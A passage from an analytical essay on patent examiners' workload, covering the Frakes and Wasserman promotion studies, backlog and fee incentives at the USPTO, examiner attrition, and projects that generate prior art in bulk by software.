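A rise in submissions increases reviewers' work only if the submissions reach them. In Japan, the December surge in applications had not reached examiners by the following spring. The patent office first reported that requests for examination had risen by 6.2 percent that December, but later revised this to a fall of 1.4 percent. For 2025 as a whole, JPO's *Statistical Report (Overview)* (2026) gives 223,235 requests, 2.3 percent fewer than in 2024, even though applications rose by 17 percent.

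Much of the work could still arrive, because applicants have three years from filing to request an examination. They requested one for 78 percent of the applications filed in 2022. At that rate, the 51,600 extra applications from December would lead to about 40,000 requests, or 18 percent of a normal year's total. Spread evenly over three years, this would add 6 percent a year. But if the applications are mostly defensive, applicants may request very few examinations, since an application can block later patents as soon as it is published.

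In Japan, the examination load stayed almost constant while submissions fell. Applicants filed 16 percent fewer applications in 2022 than in 2011 but requested examination of only 3 percent fewer, because the share with a request rose from 68 to 78 percent. The US office examines ordinary applications without a separate request, so a 2 percent rise in US filings may create more immediate work for examiners than a 17 percent rise in Japan.

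Posting a preprint likewise does not by itself create work for peer reviewers, since arXiv's moderators screen papers but do not referee them. A preprint needs full peer review only when its authors send it to a journal or conference, and it may need several reviews if it keeps getting rejected.

The submissions that reach a reviewer vary greatly in length and complexity. Naito compares a patent application that has 3 claims and a 10-page description with one that has 50 claims, a 120-page description and 80 cited references. Each counts as one application. If AI makes long applications as easy to produce as short ones, reviewers' workload could rise sharply even if the number of applications stays the same.

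The number of claims in a patent application can understate the work of examining it, because one claim can refer to several others. Suppose an application begins with three separate claims, and every later claim adds a feature to "any of the preceding claims". The fourth claim then has three possible versions, one for each of the first three. The fifth has six, because it can build on any of the first three claims or on any version of the fourth. The number doubles with each further claim, so the tenth has 192 versions. An examiner therefore has to consider many more than ten combinations, though they don't have to search for each one separately.

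Japan has prohibited this way of stacking claims in applications filed since April 2022, partly to reduce examiners' workload. About 65 percent of applications used it before the ban, compared with 2.6 percent in 2025, according to Sonoda & Kobayashi. An application with ten claims may therefore take less time to examine in Japan now than in 2021, but counts of applications and claims don't reflect this.

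## What less time per application does to patent decisions

The arithmetic of review does not show how quickly detection falls as reviewers get less time. Patent examination offers a way to measure this, because the US patent office gives examiners less time per application as they are promoted. An examiner at GS-14 gets about half as much time as one at GS-7.

Frakes and Wasserman followed examiners through these promotions and found that the examiners' grant rates rose after each one. They estimated the total increase from GS-7 to GS-14 at 9 to 19 percentage points in their 2014 working paper and 10 to 19 in the version published in 2017. The range is wide mostly because the estimate depends on how one accounts for experience.

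### The same examiners before and after promotion

A plain comparison of junior and senior examiners would be misleading, since the people who stay long enough to reach GS-14 may have been generous from the start. Frakes and Wasserman therefore compared examiners with their own earlier selves. Their main regression covers about 1.16 million applications and has roughly this form:

grant = examiner + year + grade + experience + error

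Here *grant* is 1 if the application became a patent and 0 if it didn't. The examiner term is a separate constant for each examiner, which captures how generous that person is in general. The year term captures anything that affected the whole office, such as a policy change. The grade term then shows how an examiner's chance of granting a patent changes with promotion. The table gives the results in percentage points relative to GS-7.

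| Grade | Hours for an AI application | Change in grant rate | Change after allowing for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

These changes are large, given that examiners granted 68 percent of the applications they decided. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner, the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, which would mean 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. Grant rates rose with promotion in all 37 technology groups they tested, although in a few groups the rate dipped after the first promotion.

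The figures also show roughly how detection depends on time. With a GS-7 examiner's hours, about 54 of every 100 applications would become patents and 46 would not. With a GS-14 examiner's hours, the number refused would fall from 46 to about 36, or to about 27 on the larger estimate. Halving the time therefore loses roughly 22 to 40 percent of the refusals. Granting half the applications unread would lose about 50 percent, so if those refusals were correct, hurrying every application does less harm. These estimates apply only to the range of hours in the data, and an examiner with 5 hours instead of 23 might miss almost everything.

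When examiners have less time, the rejections they stop making are mostly the time-consuming ones. Obviousness accounts for 45 percent of the grounds for rejection that examiners raise, and this share falls by about 5 points between GS-7 and GS-14. The use of other grounds, including lack of novelty, levels off but doesn't decline. Frakes and Wasserman could see only whether an examiner had raised an obviousness rejection. Rejecting one minor claim therefore counts the same as rejecting the whole application, so the real loss of scrutiny could be larger or smaller.

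The evidence on searching for prior art is weaker. A granted patent lists the prior art that the applicant and the examiner cited, and examiners supplied 55 percent of it on average. Their share is 5 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7, but only 2 points lower after allowing for experience. The measure also covers only granted patents, and promotion changes which applications are granted. A drop in examiners' own searching would matter because earlier research showed that, when they reject a claim, they rely more on documents they found themselves than on the applicant's.

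Frakes and Wasserman think hurried examiners rarely try to save time by issuing a vague rejection instead of a grant, because even a poor rejection takes longer to write and tends to draw a reply that the examiner must then spend more time on.

### Time, experience and signing authority

A promoted examiner gets less time per application, but also has more experience, earns more and, at the top grades, works with less supervision. Any of these other differences could raise the grant rate.

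Experience is the hardest factor to separate from the others. Examiners gain one year of experience every calendar year, so a regression with a constant for each examiner and each year cannot estimate the effect of a year's experience. Frakes and Wasserman avoided this problem by grouping experience into two-year blocks, assuming, for example, that an examiner with four years' experience behaves like one with five. They could then separate the effect of experience from that of grade because examiners spend different amounts of time at each grade, especially from GS-12 upwards.

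Experience had a different effect from promotion. Grant rates rise by 7 percentage points after an examiner's first two years, stay there for a few years, then decline, and are back to their starting level after 14 years. An earlier study by Lemley and Sampat (2012) found that grant rates simply rise with experience. It covered about 10,000 applications filed in a single month and had no data on promotions, so it could not separate the effect of experience from the effect of having fewer hours per application.

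The pattern within each grade is more persuasive than the averages. Examiners' grant rates jump when they are promoted, then drift down while they stay at that grade. At GS-14, where people stay for years, the rate after nine years is more than 5 percentage points below its level just after promotion. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners learn to write better rejections over time, but that a promotion takes away some of the time they need to write them. The jumps would be much less convincing if grant rates also rose between promotions.

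This pattern is also evidence against higher pay as the explanation. Examiners get regular raises within a grade, while their hours per application stay the same. At GS-14, the difference between two of the steps is about $19,000 a year. If higher pay made examiners more lenient, grant rates would rise after these raises too.

Up to GS-13, near the top of the scale, a senior colleague has to approve an examiner's decisions. An examiner can then earn the right to sign first office actions alone, and at GS-14 the right to sign everything. But most of the increase comes before any formal change in authority. Of the 10.3 points in the table's last column, 6.6 had already appeared by the time an examiner first reached GS-13.

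Supervisors might still informally relax their oversight as they come to trust an examiner. Frakes and Wasserman can't exclude this, but they note that an examiner who took advantage of lighter supervision would have little reason to cut back mainly on obviousness. To match the fall in grant rates within each grade, supervisors would also have to relax as soon as an examiner was promoted and then slowly become stricter again. That seems less likely than an examiner adjusting to a tighter schedule.

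A remaining possibility is that promoted examiners get better applications. The researchers checked this using two traits an examiner can't influence, whether the applicant was a large organization and whether the application had first been filed in Europe and Japan. The share of applications from large organizations changed only slightly at the lowest grades, and the share first filed in Europe and Japan did not change meaningfully with grade.

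The results are least certain for examiners who are promoted quickly. Frakes and Wasserman can separate the effect of less time per application from the effect of experience only when an examiner stays at a grade for a while, and most examiners at the junior grades move on within a year. The figures for GS-12 and above are therefore more reliable than those for GS-9.

### The quality of the extra patents

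A higher grant rate after promotion might be an improvement if junior examiners refused too many good applications. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time decide correctly on average, but determining whether the extra patents are bad requires separate evidence.

In the working paper, Frakes and Wasserman found that as examiners rose through the grades, owners were generally less likely to renew the patents those examiners granted, and later patents were less likely to cite them. Both measures are indirect, because owners let valid patents lapse when the product fails, and a patent on an invention everyone already knew about could attract many citations.

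The published version instead uses decisions by the European and Japanese patent offices, which both spend more on each application than the US office does. Among 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied to both offices, both offices allowed 44 percent. The rate was 7 percentage points lower for patents that examiners granted at GS-14 than for those granted at GS-7.

The seven-point difference suggests that the extra patents are much weaker than the average one, because they are only a fraction of the total. Suppose 100 applications produce 54 patents with GS-7 hours and 64 with GS-14 hours, and that both foreign offices would allow half of the first group and 43 percent of the second. That is about 27 inventions in either case, so hardly any of the ten extra patents would have passed abroad. If promotion instead adds 19 patents, about 4 of them would have passed. This calculation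 is rough because the estimates have wide margins of error, and inventors who file on three continents may not be typical.

A foreign refusal doesn't prove that a US patent is invalid. The European office examines in teams, so time spent isn't the only difference between its decisions and American ones. An applicant may lose interest in a foreign market and stop replying to the examiner there. The comparison also misses US patents that should have been granted with narrower claims, because the foreign examiner negotiates a separate set of claims.

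These results all come from changes in the official hours, whereas a surge of AI-written applications would first make examiners busier. Shu, Tian and Zhan (2022), in *Patent Quality, Firm Value, and Investor Underreaction*, found that busier examiners allow lower-quality patents, though quality declines less among experienced examiners. That smaller decline fits the learning that Frakes and Wasserman saw within each grade. It is also a reason to worry about responding to a surge with rapid hiring, which would leave an office with many inexperienced examiners.

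### Patents on drugs

Drug patents allow a sharper test. Companies usually patent a drug's active ingredient first. Later they often apply for *secondary patents* on other features, such as a slow-release capsule or a new way of taking the drug. These patents can keep cheaper generics off the market for longer.

Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, expected examiners' time to matter more for secondary patents than for patents on active ingredients. A chemical structure defines an active ingredient precisely, the patent office has long had good tools for searching such structures, and the law has fairly clear rules for comparing similar compounds. Whether it was obvious to put a known compound in a slow-release capsule is a vaguer question, and examiners have more places to look for an answer.

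The study examined 2,678 secondary patents and 624 active-ingredient patents that had European counterparts and were listed in the Orange Book, the US drug regulator's register of patents on approved drugs. US examiners at grade GS-11 get nearly 25 hours for these applications, and those at GS-14 get fewer than 18. The European office allowed the counterparts of about 84 percent of the secondary patents, but the rate was roughly 10 points lower when a GS-14 examiner had granted the US patent than when a GS-11 examiner had. The examiner's grade made no visible difference for active-ingredient patents.

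The researchers had the exact date of each promotion, so they could also look at the periods immediately before and after it. The European allowance rate was fairly flat before promotion, then dropped by more than 10 points for about six months and returned to its old level within a year.

The recovery is hard to explain by time alone, because the examiner's hours per application stay low after the promotion. Frakes and Wasserman think examiners adapt and keep improving with experience. If so, the drop just after a promotion overstates how much a permanent cut in hours lowers quality, although the comparison between grades suggests that some of the loss lasts. They also consider an alternative explanation, that newly promoted examiners celebrate by slacking off for a while.

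They tested this with a February 2010 reform that gave every examiner two more hours per application, regardless of grade. After the reform, the European allowance rate rose by 9.1 points for secondary patents and did not change for active ingredients. Because the extra time came without promotions, examiners celebrating a promotion can't explain the improvement.

But the improvement is suspiciously large. Two hours are only about a tenth of the total, yet they seem to have raised quality almost as much as the difference between GS-14 and GS-11, which the researchers treat as a 50 percent increase in time. Other changes the patent office made in 2010 may have contributed. It began to give examiners partial credit for final rejections and for interviews they initiated, and it changed how it appraised their work. All examiners got the extra hours and the new incentives at about the same time,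 so no comparison group can separate their effects.

The contrast between the two kinds of patent is also less certain than it looks. The study includes only 624 active-ingredient patents, so it could miss a real effect on them. Even if promotion affected both kinds equally, the study's most powerful comparison would show a difference at least as large as the one observed about one time in five by chance. Several comparisons point the same way, which is somewhat reassuring, but they use largely the same patents.

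### Whether closer examination is worth its cost

Lemley (2001) argued in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* that even if more time would prevent bad patents, it might be cheaper to leave them alone until somebody tries to enforce one. About 2 percent of patents lead to a lawsuit, and fewer than one in 500 go to trial. Lemley guessed that about 5 percent are either litigated or licensed for royalties. An examiner who spends more time on every application therefore spends most of the extra time on patents that nobody will ever use against anyone, while a court can study the few important ones in detail.

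Few people would want the patent office to hold the equivalent of a full trial, with a thousand hours of examination, for every application. Lemley uses this example to show that everyone already accepts some ignorance and the disagreement is over how much.

Lemley then estimated what would happen if the office doubled an examiner's time from 18 to 36 hours:

- Obtaining a patent would cost about 50 percent more, mainly in office fees and attorneys' work on additional rejections. Even with 10 percent fewer applications, total costs would rise by $1.52 billion a year.
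- The office would issue 10 percent fewer patents, which would save 10 percent of the $2.62 billion that companies spent on patent lawsuits and licensing, or $262 million.

The 10 percent was an assumption, as Lemley acknowledged. Nobody then had data on how many patents more time would prevent.

In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) replaced it with estimates from the promotion data, which by then covered 3.9 million applications, and reached the opposite conclusion. They calculate that doubling examiners' time would cut the number of patents by 27 percent and patent lawsuits by 44 percent. Lawsuits would fall by more because a patent from a GS-14 examiner is more likely to end up in court than one from a GS-7 examiner.

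| Effect of doubling examiners' hours | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Extra staff costs at the patent office | −660 |
| Savings on lawsuits in federal court | +491 |
| Savings on challenges at the patent office's own tribunal | +112 |
| Savings on applicants' attorneys | +301 |
| Net benefit | +244 |

The two sides' opposite conclusions depend more on attorneys' fees than on their apparent disagreement about how many bad patents more time would catch. Even if more time saved 44 percent of Lemley's $2.62 billion, the benefit would be $1.15 billion, still less than his cost of $1.52 billion. Lemley expected closer examination to create a lot of extra work for applicants' lawyers, while Frakes and Wasserman expect it to save them work.

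Without the $301 million in savings for applicants, Frakes and Wasserman's estimate of the benefits falls to $603 million, slightly less than the cost of the staff. The savings figure comes from a comparison in which applications handled by GS-14 examiners, who get less time, went through 0.56 more office actions than those handled by GS-7 examiners. They take this to mean that examiners with more time write better rejections and settle matters sooner. But the comparison includes only applications with fewer than three office actions, so it leaves out the long disputes in which a determined examiner could create the most work.

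The value of avoided lawsuits is also uncertain, because most patent suits end early and nobody knows how much money is at stake in most of them. The central estimate of the savings is $572 million before discounting, with a range of $332 million to $882 million depending on how far cases are assumed to proceed. If many more cases involve large sums than that estimate assumes, the savings could reach $2.3 billion.

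Correcting other omissions would strengthen the case for closer examination. Frakes and Wasserman don't count the higher prices that an invalid patent allows its owner to charge, the research that competitors abandon because of it, or licensing costs. If 27 percent fewer patents saved 27 percent of the $524 million a year that Lemley estimated for licensing, the extra $141 million would be enough to justify closer examination even without any savings on attorneys. But both calculations treat every avoided lawsuit as a gain, including those avoided because an examiner wrongly refused a good patent, and neither counts the inventor's loss.

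The patent office would struggle to double its examiners' time quickly. It would need 7.7 million more hours a year, the work of more than 4,000 full-time examiners at 1,800 hours each.

Lemley's argument is weakest when the important patents are easy to recognize early. Secondary patents in the Orange Book are one example, because drug companies litigate them almost 100 times as often as the average patent. The drug study estimates that giving examiners 50 percent more time on all secondary drug applications would cost $20 million a year and save $44 million in litigation. It also estimates that generics would arrive a combined 18.5 years earlier, which could mean one year earlier for each of 18 or 19 drugs. The 18.5 years includes a guess that courts would have removed half of the delay anyway. The litigation savings alone would more than cover the cost.

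AI could strengthen Lemley's argument in other fields. If cheap drafting mainly adds patents that their owners never enforce, an even larger share of extra examination time would go to patents that don't matter. But if AI also lets owners find and contact possible infringers cheaply, they may start to enforce patents that used to sit unused, and his 5 percent figure would be too low.

### Negotiation, skill and other explanations

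Senior examiners may grant more patents because they are better at reaching agreement with applicants. An examiner who finds a claim too broad can reject it and wait for a reply, or propose narrower wording by phone. If the applicant agrees, the examiner writes the change into the application as an *examiner's amendment* and allows the patent. deGrazia, Pairolero and Teodorescu argue in *Examination Incentives, Learning, and Patent Office Outcomes* that such negotiation accounts for much of the apparent laxity, because it lets examiners grant patents faster without lowering the standard.

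Negotiation could also explain why written obviousness rejections become less common. An examiner who persuades an applicant to give up a doubtful claim has enforced the obviousness rule without writing a rejection. In Frakes and Wasserman's data, this would look like less scrutiny.

However, negotiation doesn't easily explain the foreign results. If senior examiners narrowed claims as effectively as junior ones rejected them, the inventions they approved should do about as well in Europe and Japan as those junior examiners approved, but they do worse. The extra US patents may be valid but narrow, and the foreign offices may have refused broader versions of the same inventions. Only a comparison of the final claims could settle this. Negotiating skill should also grow with practice, which would make grant rates rise the longer an examiner stays at a grade, but they fall. Less time probably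 leads examiners both to negotiate some applications they would otherwise have rejected and to miss problems in others.

*Screening Property Rights for Innovation*, by Matcham and Schankerman, also models examination as a negotiation over several rounds. Applicants may claim more than they are entitled to, and examiners care to some degree about making the right decision, apart from their rewards for output. Matcham and Schankerman find that screening works fairly well. Time pressure could still do harm, because they assess the process as a whole, while the promotion studies look at the applications whose outcome changes when examiners have less time. An office might remove most of the excess from most applications and still grant tens of thousands of patents a year that it would refuse with more time. The model also relies on assumptions about motives that nobody observes, so its result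 depends more on theory than a before-and-after comparison does.

Many patent lawyers doubt that time is the main problem. In a comment on a blog post by Frakes and Wasserman (2018), an anonymous reader who claimed to have read thousands of patent files said their team could usually find far better prior art in about 10 minutes than the examiner had found. The reader blamed examiners' limited knowledge of the technology and predicted that more time would bring "a flurry of frustrating new rejections" that applicants would easily overcome.

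The same examiner grants more patents immediately after a promotion. Their skill has not changed, so lack of skill can't explain the increase, though it could explain why a patent office makes many mistakes even with generous hours. The anecdote is also a poor guide to the average application, because litigators study granted patents that are worth fighting over. Their search is also easier because they know which product the patent threatens, which an examiner usually doesn't know.

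*What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) provides more systematic evidence that time alone may not be enough. Many of the drug patents that courts invalidated had the same owner, examiner and attorney. Examiners had copied rejections from one application to the next, and applicants had copied their answers, so the files looked nearly identical. At the patent office, the patents that later survived a court challenge differed little from those that failed. The study recommends examining important drug patents more thoroughly, but warns against simply adding hours and hoping for better work.

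An examiner with more time could search further, but the bonuses reward pasting in the same rejection and using the spare hours to finish another application.

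## What a backlog does to the patent office

The promotion studies compare examiners who get different amounts of time per application but work under the same backlog, so they don't show the effect of the backlog. An office that is years behind has reasons to raise quotas, cut training and prefer grants to rejections, all of which would affect examiners at every grade.

### Rejected applications come back

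American applicants can restart the examination after a final rejection as many times as they like. With a request for continued examination, the application keeps its place in the queue, while a continuation keeps the original filing date but goes to the back. Together, these repeat filings grew from 11 percent of applications in fiscal year 1980 to 40 percent in 2012, according to Frakes and Wasserman (2015), in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?*

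Each grant can therefore save the office some later work. If examiners grant a share a of applications in each round, and a share r of rejected applicants file again, the average number of rounds per application is

1 / (1 − (1 − a)r)

Suppose examiners grant half of the applications in each round and 80 percent of rejected applicants refile. The average application then goes through 1.67 rounds. If examiners grant 70 percent instead, the average falls to 1.32, which saves 21 percent of the work if every round takes equally long. If only 20 percent of rejected applicants refile, the same increase in the grant rate saves just 4 percent. An overloaded office therefore saves the most work by being lenient in fields where rejected applicants often refile. AI may create more such fields, because it makes a new set of claims easy to write.

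Frakes and Wasserman looked for this pattern in yearly data on 4.7 million applications from 1991 to 2010, divided into 37 technology groups. Applicants in software, medical devices and genetics refile often, while those in furniture and clothing seldom do. The researchers classified each group by its refiling rate at the start of the period, so later changes in examiners' behavior could not affect the classification. Then they tracked the gap in grant rates between groups with high and low refiling. A change that affected all groups equally, such as a general decline in application quality, would not alter this gap.

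To identify when the office was short of resources, they also calculated, for each year, the ratio of the fees that existing patents would bring in to the cost of examining the backlog. This ratio improved in the early 1990s, fell by 23 percent between 1994 and 1995, and kept declining for most of the next 15 years. The backlog grew by 14 percent in the first half of the 1990s and by 114 percent in the second half.

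The gap in grant rates between high-refiling fields and the others hardly changed while the office had adequate resources. It widened by about 11 percentage points between 1994 and 1995, and by 2008 it was about 16 points wider than in 1991. Patents in high-refiling fields also gained about 1.3 allowed claims relative to the others by 2006, so applicants there may have received both more patents and broader ones. Meanwhile, refiling in those fields fell relative to the others, which is the result an overloaded office would want.

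This is good evidence of a bias only if the two kinds of field would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they did for nearly ten years before the backlog grew. The result also holds with software and business methods excluded, where courts made more inventions patentable in the 1990s. It is stronger for large organizations, which refile more than small ones.

The timing is harder to explain, because about two-thirds of the widening happened in a single year, before most of the growth in the backlog. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that the office quickly reached the limit of how much it was willing to distort its decisions. But in June 1995 the United States also began to measure a patent's life from its first filing date instead of its grant date. Refiling now used up part of the patent's life, so persistent applicants had a new reason to settle early. The researchers got similar results when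 they controlled for the change in patent length, but this method can't easily rule out the effect of a legal change that mainly affects people who refile. However, the legal change doesn't obviously explain the additional claims.

The office's way of counting could also inflate the later figures. If an applicant gives up a rejected application and files a continuation, the office counts the first application as closed without a grant. If the applicant requests continued examination instead, the office doesn't count it as closed. A shift from continuations to requests therefore raises the official grant rate even if examiners are no more lenient. Requests made up nearly 75 percent of repeat filings from 2000 onward. The researchers tested grant rates that include the requests, but their main results use the office's count.

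It's also unclear how the office's overall interests would influence thousands of individual examiners. At least one former supervisor told the researchers that leaders of an office short of resources would push for faster grants. In 2013 the office's training staff asked supervisors to teach examiners to identify allowable claims sooner, partly to reduce requests for continued examination, but that could simply be good practice. The gap widened more in fields with experienced examiners, whose decisions get less review, so a uniform order to all examiners probably wasn't the only cause.

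### Fees that depend on grants

Fees fund the patent office, which has long charged less for examination than examination costs. The table shows what a large company paid around 2011, from figures Frakes and Wasserman collected. Small organizations paid half.

| Stage | Fee | Average cost to the office |
|---|---|---|
| First examination | $1,090 | $3,594 |
| Request for continued examination | $810 | $1,696 |
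| Issuing the patent | $1,510 | Small |
| Three renewals | $7,570 | Almost nothing |

An application that ended in rejection cost the office about $2,500 more than the applicant paid, and each request for continued examination added almost $900 to the loss. An owner who renewed a patent to the end of its term paid the office another $9,080. More than half of the office's patent budget came from fees it collects only after granting a patent.

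Frakes and Wasserman (2013), in *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?*, tested whether the patent office's funding affected its decisions. They found that when money was short, the office granted relatively more patents to large organizations, which pay full fees, and in fields where owners usually renew their patents. Because this happened only when money was short, they think officials wanted to keep up with the work, not to enlarge the budget. Their later study found separate fee and refiling effects, each of which remained after controlling for the other.

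Money may be a weaker motive now. Kappos (2026), who led the office from 2009 to 2013, writes in *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos* that it had no meaningful reserve when fee income fell in the 2009 downturn. Congress gave the office the power to set its own fees in 2011, and it has since built a reserve. In fiscal year 2025, its total costs for patents and trademarks were $4.6 billion, $196 million more than its revenue (USPTO, 2026). A reserve can cover a deficit of that size for a while, but it doesn't reduce refiling, which would still create work even if applicants paid its full cost.

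### Quotas and deadlines

Examiners also have to meet production targets within fixed periods. In *Procrastination in the Workplace* (2016), Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners completed nearly half of their first office actions immediately before a deadline.

An examiner could finish early and hand everything in at the end, so bunching doesn't prove that the work is rushed. To test for procrastination, the researchers used the gradual introduction of telework, which reduced direct supervision. Bunching rose as soon as examiners began working from home. The main harm they found was delay, because rushed first actions needed more correction in later rounds. They estimated that procrastination could account for nearly a sixth of the backlog's annual growth.

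A deadline seems to do different damage from a permanent cut in hours. The cut leads examiners to grant more patents, while the deadline leads them to send out weak first letters and repair them later. Examiners would presumably put off work until near the deadline even without a backlog, but when a backlog leads managers to raise quotas, they have more to finish in the last few days.

If the patent office misses its deadlines for handling an application, the law extends the resulting patent to compensate the owner. A patent that an overloaded office grants by mistake may therefore also expire later than it otherwise would. In fiscal year 2025, the USPTO aimed to send 80 percent of its letters within these deadlines and sent 74 percent.

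### Examiners leave

The backlog peaked at about 838,000 applications in January 2025. That September, the office set a goal of fewer than 599,000, a level it last had in 2020, but gave no date for reaching it. It has given examiners more applications and less training, and has expanded its use of AI search tools. By August 2026 the backlog had fallen to about 756,000, according to GAO's November 2026 report.

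GAO found that the office is unlikely to reach its goal before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave, even with the higher workload. The backlog fell by some 32,000 in the eleven months after September 2025, and at that rate the remaining 157,000 would take until early 2031, about the same date.

The share of examiners who leave each year rose from 2.9 percent in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6 percent in 2025. The office had 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal year 2024, so the increase means roughly 420 more departures a year. At 1,800 hours per examiner and 20 hours per application, 420 examiners could examine about 38,000 applications a year, slightly more than the backlog's current annual decline. Replacing them takes time, and new examiners get more hours per application.

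It is less certain that pressure to reduce the backlog drove these examiners out. The office announced its goal in the last month of fiscal year 2025, after most of that year's departures. Attrition stayed high during the campaign but didn't rise further, at 7.6 percent in the twelve months to August 2026. The Trump administration was also cutting the federal workforce in 2025, which may have led some examiners to leave.

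Earlier evidence connects quotas with departures. From 2002 to 2006, one examiner left for nearly every two the office hired, and in a GAO survey, 67 percent of examiners named production goals among the main reasons people might leave. GAO recommended in 2007 that the office reexamine the assumptions behind those goals, and the office agreed. The survey didn't record why people actually left, but it shows what examiners themselves considered reasons to leave while the backlog was growing.

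The new report's warning about quality is based on interviews. Former officials, representatives of the examiners' union and others told GAO that heavier workloads and less training could keep attrition high and make examination worse. The union has an interest in lighter quotas, but its members also know best what they have stopped doing to meet the current ones. Backlog, attrition and waiting times are measured, but those figures don't show whether examiners now miss more invalid claims. The evidence on shorter hours makes this likely, but confirming it would require rechecking a sample of recent decisions.

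After GAO's 2025 report on examiners' complaints, the patent office replied that its own data showed no quality problem and that examiners had enough time, according to MLex's *USPTO responds to GAO report, says pendency comes with trade-offs* (2025). It also defended a trade-off between time and quality as necessary to keep waits short. Both answers can be true only if the loss of quality is small. In April 2026, USPTO described its campaign as reducing the backlog "while improving quality." The office's director also told Congress that timely patents help inventors raise capital and create jobs.

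### A smaller backlog and a longer wait

The average wait for a final decision rose by 11 percent between January 2025 and August 2026, while the backlog shrank. Part of the rise may be a statistical effect. The average covers applications that the office has finished, so finishing old ones raises it.

Work may also be moving to a later stage. An application leaves the official backlog once an examiner sends the first letter, even if the applicant keeps arguing for two more years. Requests for continued examination "have ballooned," partly because the office has worked through so many new applications, according to Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests*. Some increase is inevitable, since more first decisions lead to more final rejections. But if examiners now write worse first letters, more applicants will also have a good reason to continue.

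The office can therefore get caught in a loop. A large backlog leads it to raise quotas and cut training. Examiners then write weaker first actions, which cause more repeat work, and some examiners leave, so the backlog becomes harder to clear. Granting more patents relieves the pressure for a while but also makes filing more attractive, including to applicants with weak inventions. *Improving Patent Quality by Reducing the Patent Office's Backlog of Applications*, an essay by Frakes and Wasserman in The Regulatory Review, argues that the backlog itself may be a key cause of bad patents.

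No single study has examined the whole loop. The evidence that giving examiners less time per application leads to more grants is strong, and the evidence on refiling is reasonably good. The evidence that quotas lead examiners to leave comes mainly from examiners' own accounts. Nobody has measured how much a rise in the grant rate increases later filings at the US office.

*Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) proposes giving examiners more time, limiting repeat applications and changing the fees. The office tried to limit repeat applications in 2007, but withdrew the rules two years later after applicants challenged them in court. The office may need Congress to change the law.

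Charging the full cost of each repeat examination looks easier, and it would pay for the extra work and discourage applicants who have little to add. But earlier studies found that small increases in examination fees hardly reduce filings, probably because attorneys cost much more than the fees. The office also can't collect more in total than it spends, so higher examination fees would mean lower fees for issuing or renewing patents, and cheaper renewal would lead owners to keep more weak patents in force. A fee change takes about two years, according to Kappos, and the office's power to set fees was due to expire in 2026 unless Congress extended it.

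Money alone wouldn't keep experienced examiners, but a lack of it can make the loop worse. During the 2009 downturn, the patent office froze hiring and suspended training. In the fiscal year through May 2010, it lost 127 examiners and replaced nine.

The easiest change would be to include requests for continued examination in the target. As long as the target counts only applications awaiting a first decision, managers can get closer to it by moving examiners' time from old cases to new ones. Including both would show whether the office was finishing cases or only starting more of them.

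## Machine-generated prior art and the examiner's search

An examiner's workload can grow even if nobody files more applications. Searching for prior art takes up nearly half of an examiner's time, and each new technical publication adds material to search. Several projects have used software to publish inventions in bulk to try to stop anyone from patenting them. These projects could raise the time each application needs (L in the earlier arithmetic) without changing the number of applications (V).

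### Publishing inventions in bulk

Companies often publish inventions they don't want to patent so that competitors can't patent them either. The journal Research Disclosure has printed such *defensive publications* since 1960, and IBM contributed so many that it got its own section. *Patents in an Era of Infinite Monkeys and Artificial Intelligence* (Hattenbach and Glucoft, 2015) reports that IBM's disclosures have drawn thousands of citations and forced competitors to narrow their claims.

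In 2016 the artist Alexander Reben began using a program to generate prior art without any inventors. He aims to publish "all possible new prior art" on his website, All Prior Art. The program recombines text from US patents and published applications, and the site posts the results for anyone to use. Reben expects most of them to be nonsense, but each costs almost nothing to produce, so he needs only a few to be useful. He wants to make ideas free, encourage patent reform and preempt patent trolls, companies that make money by suing over patents.

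The program could generate about 36,000 ideas a minute, according to *Computer Generated Prior Art*, a blog post by the law firm Nutter. Schneider (2022) reports in *Procedurally Generated Prior Art* that the site had published more than 570 million by March 2022. At full speed, the program would have produced that many in 11 days, so it can't have run that fast for long. *All Prior Art* (2016), a MetaFilter discussion, quotes the site's About page, where Reben wrote that it was running on an old server in his studio. His companion site, All The Claims, recombines the language of patent claims instead.

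Cloem, a French company, used a more targeted method. Its software took a set of existing claims and replaced words with narrower terms (such as "bolt" for "fastener"), names of parts ("wheel" for "car") or opposites. A claim with ten replaceable words and three options for each has 59,049 versions. Hattenbach and Glucoft say the software could produce tens of thousands of variants from one set of claims, many of them nonsensical. A company could publish variants of a competitor's claims to stop the competitor from patenting improvements to its invention. It could also file the best variants as its own patent claims.

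All the Patents is a newer project by Damien Riehl, a lawyer, and Mike Bommarito, who co-founded a legal data company. They had the idea after Riehl's earlier project, All the Music, generated more than 400 billion melodies, according to All the Patents' *About* page. All the Patents' *How It Works* describes four steps:

1. Collect all existing patents.
2. Separate each patent into its individual claims.
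3. Use a language model to convert each claim into a list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings get similar numbers, and group the similar ones.
4. Generate "every possible combination" of the claims.

The last step can't be carried out literally. One million claims, a small fraction of the total, form about 500 billion pairs. At All Prior Art's speed, generating those pairs would take 26 years, and generating every set of three would take almost 9 million years. Grouping the claims presumably lets Riehl and Bommarito concentrate on related ones, but the project's website doesn't give the number of combinations or their cost. All the Patents' *Resources* page lists talks, a podcast and the platform that originally hosted the project, but no data set, and combinations that the public can't find won't block anyone's patent.

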